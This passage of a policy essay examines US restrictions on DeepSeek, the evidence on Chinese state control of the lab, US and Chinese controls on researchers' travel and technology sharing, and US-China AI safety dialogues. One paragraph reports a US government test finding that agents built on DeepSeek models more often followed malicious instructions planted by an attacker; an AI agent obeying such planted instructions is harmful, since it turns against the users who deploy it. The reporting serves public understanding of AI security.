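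A year later, a panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which would have required American suppliers to get a licence to export to them. The Trump administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

On 20 October 2026, China protested a Department of Homeland Security order that was dated 24 July but not published until October. The order required federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on its models, and to remove them from their computer systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies could ask for an exception, for example if removal would harm a critical function. The order did not apply to national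 security systems, but a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek's use in intelligence systems. Private companies and citizens could still use the models.

China's commerce ministry called the restrictions discriminatory and demanded that Washington withdraw them immediately, according to China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026). The ministry threatened "all necessary measures" if the restrictions caused substantive harm. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". Four days earlier, Chinese ministries had proposed their own export limits on 23 AI technologies, so both governments were treating AI as a security matter.

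### Does guarding a company mean running it?

According to Bot Mutiny, Homeland Security called DeepSeek "a foreign, privately-owned company" and based its case mainly on the facts that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems. The department did not claim that the Chinese state runs DeepSeek, and its argument does not depend on whether officials have ever spoken to Liang Wenfeng.

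It works well for DeepSeek's app, which sends users' prompts to China, but less well for open weights that an American company runs on its own servers. The department warned that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which someone would have to test for, whoever controls the company.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, went further and called DeepSeek "a tool for the CCP" in Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). American critics have also pointed out that DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, and that Liang studied under a researcher whose work has military uses. Many Chinese technology companies probably have similar connections, and these connections don't show who makes DeepSeek's decisions.

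The reported travel limits and investor screening do not show whether the state runs DeepSeek, because governments guard private companies they value as well as weapons laboratories they run. If the state had been running Manus, for example, it could have stopped the sale to Meta from inside the company, without exit bans or a formal prohibition.

Ownership is better evidence, and the state's share of DeepSeek has grown. State-owned investors supplied about 27% of the money in the October 2026 round, compared with 2% in the first, according to Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology outlet summarising The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The state-owned investors included the chipmaker SMIC and the insurer China Life. The new investors together hold about 17% of DeepSeek, so the state-owned ones hold roughly 5%. Few people would say that the US government runs the chipmaker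 Intel, in which it took a stake about twice that size in August 2025.

Votes, contracts and informal pressure can matter more than the size of a stake, but on the public evidence, Liang still sets DeepSeek's direction. He told investors in May 2026 that the company wanted only to make its models more intelligent, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

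| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The state guards DeepSeek | Travel rules for staff, vetting of visitors | Several reports from anonymous sources |
| The state can force DeepSeek to cooperate | Laws that give officials access to its data and systems | Such laws exist, but no order to DeepSeek has become public |
| DeepSeek helps the military or intelligence services | Contracts, payments or records of the work | The statement of an unnamed American official |
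| The state runs DeepSeek | Power to appoint managers, or orders about research and releases | A small state stake and some official encouragement, but no known orders |

A government can decide whether its employees may use the chatbot on the basis of the second claim alone. Calling DeepSeek "state-controlled" requires the fourth claim, and OpenAI did not have evidence for it.

Three American security agencies were more careful in a joint advisory in September 2026. They accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting knowledge from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which doesn't mean the government ordered it. The Chinese internet regulator's inquiry into DeepSeek that month would also be odd if officials had planned the whole operation.

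### What American rules restrict

The United States also tries to keep valuable technology from its rivals, but most of its rules restrict sharing information rather than citizens leaving the country. Under the Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a chip company in California wants a Chinese engineer to work on a controlled design, it may need a licence before she opens the files. The rule does not cover published information or permanent residents.

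Under US export controls, an American engineer can see controlled files without a licence and fly to Beijing the next day, but he needs a licence to take the files with him or explain them there. China's Export Control Law is similar, but the reported travel-approval rule can also stop a Chinese engineer from travelling abroad even if she doesn't plan to disclose anything.

Much of the know-how for training language models falls outside American licensing rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule.

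A US rule from October 2022 comes closer to controlling people. It requires US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China, though they can still travel there without one.

A government-wide directive in force since 2017 requires people with security clearances to report private trips abroad and generally to get their agency's approval first. An employee who ignores the rule can lose the clearance and perhaps the job, but border officers will not stop the trip. She knows the rule applies to her because she applied for the clearance, and she can give it up. The specialists on China's reported list did not apply to be on it, and they may stay on it even if they leave their jobs.

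The United States can stop a citizen from leaving by refusing or revoking a passport. One ground is that the person's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy, which is almost as vague as China's Article 12(5). In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the use of this power against Philip Agee, a former intelligence officer who had campaigned to expose CIA agents abroad. The US government is not known to have used it to keep an AI researcher in the country.

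| American measure | What it restricts | Can it stop a citizen from leaving? |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export rule | Sharing controlled technology with foreigners | No |
| 2022 rule on chip work | Certain jobs and services for Chinese chipmakers | No |
| Clearance travel rules | Private trips by people who hold clearances | Not at the border |
| Passport revocation | Foreign travel by a named person | Yes |
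| Visa limits | Entry by foreigners | No |
| Security at private labs | Employees' access to company information | No |

Visa limits keep people out of a country rather than in it. Since 2020, a US presidential proclamation has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that Washington links to China's military. Those barred may then work for a Chinese lab, which is one reason such limits can help a rival.

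Private American labs also guard their secrets. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had let fewer employees see its most sensitive projects, added fingerprint scans and kept some systems offline. DeepSeek's success had reportedly sped up these changes. These measures limit the information employees can take with them, but not where they can work next. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, whereas a researcher moving from a Chinese lab to an American one might now need official approval.

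### Are guarded labs harder to steal from?

Travel limits make some kinds of spying harder. If an engineer never leaves China, a foreign intelligence service cannot have her laptop searched at its country's border or approach her in a hotel bar abroad.

But rivals can steal much of what they want from a lab without any of its staff travelling. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. He was working in California at the time. A ban on foreign travel would not have stopped the uploads, but limits on what he could copy might have.

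Stronger computer security at DeepSeek would therefore do more against theft than holding passports, and would not cost its researchers their foreign contacts.

### What rivals stop learning about each other

Suppose American planners believe that DeepSeek's unreleased model is probably six months behind the best American one but could be level with it. A few informal conversations might help them find out which is true. Without those, a cautious planner may assume the models are level and ask American labs to move faster, perhaps with less time for safety tests. Chinese planners could see that acceleration, assume the worst about its purpose and ask their own labs to do the same.

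The restrictions would also hinder an agreement between the two governments. To limit AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, each would need to know which models could carry them out, how labs test for that ability and whom to call after an accident, and engineers can answer these questions better than diplomats can.

Former US officials made a related argument in July 2026, saying that safety talks gave Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). This is a good argument for American participation, but it may make Chinese officials more cautious, because they could see the same insight as a leak. Talks are more likely to last if they focus on accidents and misuse, where both sides gain from honest answers, rather than on which country is ahead.

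Open weights reduce the problem because outsiders can test the models without DeepSeek's cooperation. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three of them and found that agents built on the most secure one were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Reviewers for *Nature* also got DeepSeek to add details about R1's safety and training data. But none of this shows what DeepSeek would do if a test of its next model went badly.

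### Who still meets whom?

Official contacts increased in 2026, even as the reported travel controls spread. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. In September the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. US officials then announced plans for an incident line that the two sides would use to warn each other about AI emergencies. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders' summit in Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement. After the DeepSeek ban in October, China's commerce ministry still urged both sides to use their AI dialogue.

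Unofficial talks continued as well. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a network of meetings between American and Chinese experts at think tanks and universities. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), R. David Edelman, who had taken part in one such dialogue for seven years, discussed its value on the sidelines of a UN conference in Geneva. These meetings can cover shared dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a professor or former official may not know how a private lab tests its unreleased models.

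There is less evidence about lab staff, and it is less encouraging. At a safety meeting in Singapore in April 2025, six weeks after the passport report, the American participants included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Wired. The only Chinese institutions it named were Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, neither of which is a company. This is consistent with Chinese labs keeping their staff at home, but it was a single event and Wired did not give a full list of participants.

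Chinese companies have been cautious inside China too. In July 2026, technology firms declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress, according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). Employees would not have needed passports to attend. The visit coincided with American accusations that Moonshot had misused Anthropic's models, which gave the firms another reason to refuse.

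DeepSeek's staff sometimes speak publicly in China. Reuters reported that Chen Deli, a senior researcher, warned at a conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang, in November 2025 that AI could take over most jobs within 20 years. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists, took place in Shanghai in July 2025. Foreigners who want to hear from Chinese labs can therefore travel to China, although the State Department's detention warning of October 2026 may deter some Americans.

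Moving a meeting to Singapore would help Chinese researchers who cannot get American visas, but those on the approval list would still need permission to go. A video call would require no travel, but the export rules would still apply, and people may be less frank when someone could be recording. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because of difficulties getting American visas. No public figures separate the effect of Chinese travel controls from that of American visas, and a count of Chinese names on a conference programme would reflect both.

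Unlike a complete ban, an approval rule lets Chinese officials send lab engineers to safety talks, which could make a delegation more useful than one made up only of diplomats. But an engineer who needs permission for her next trip, and expects questions when she returns from this one, has good reason to say only what her company has already published.
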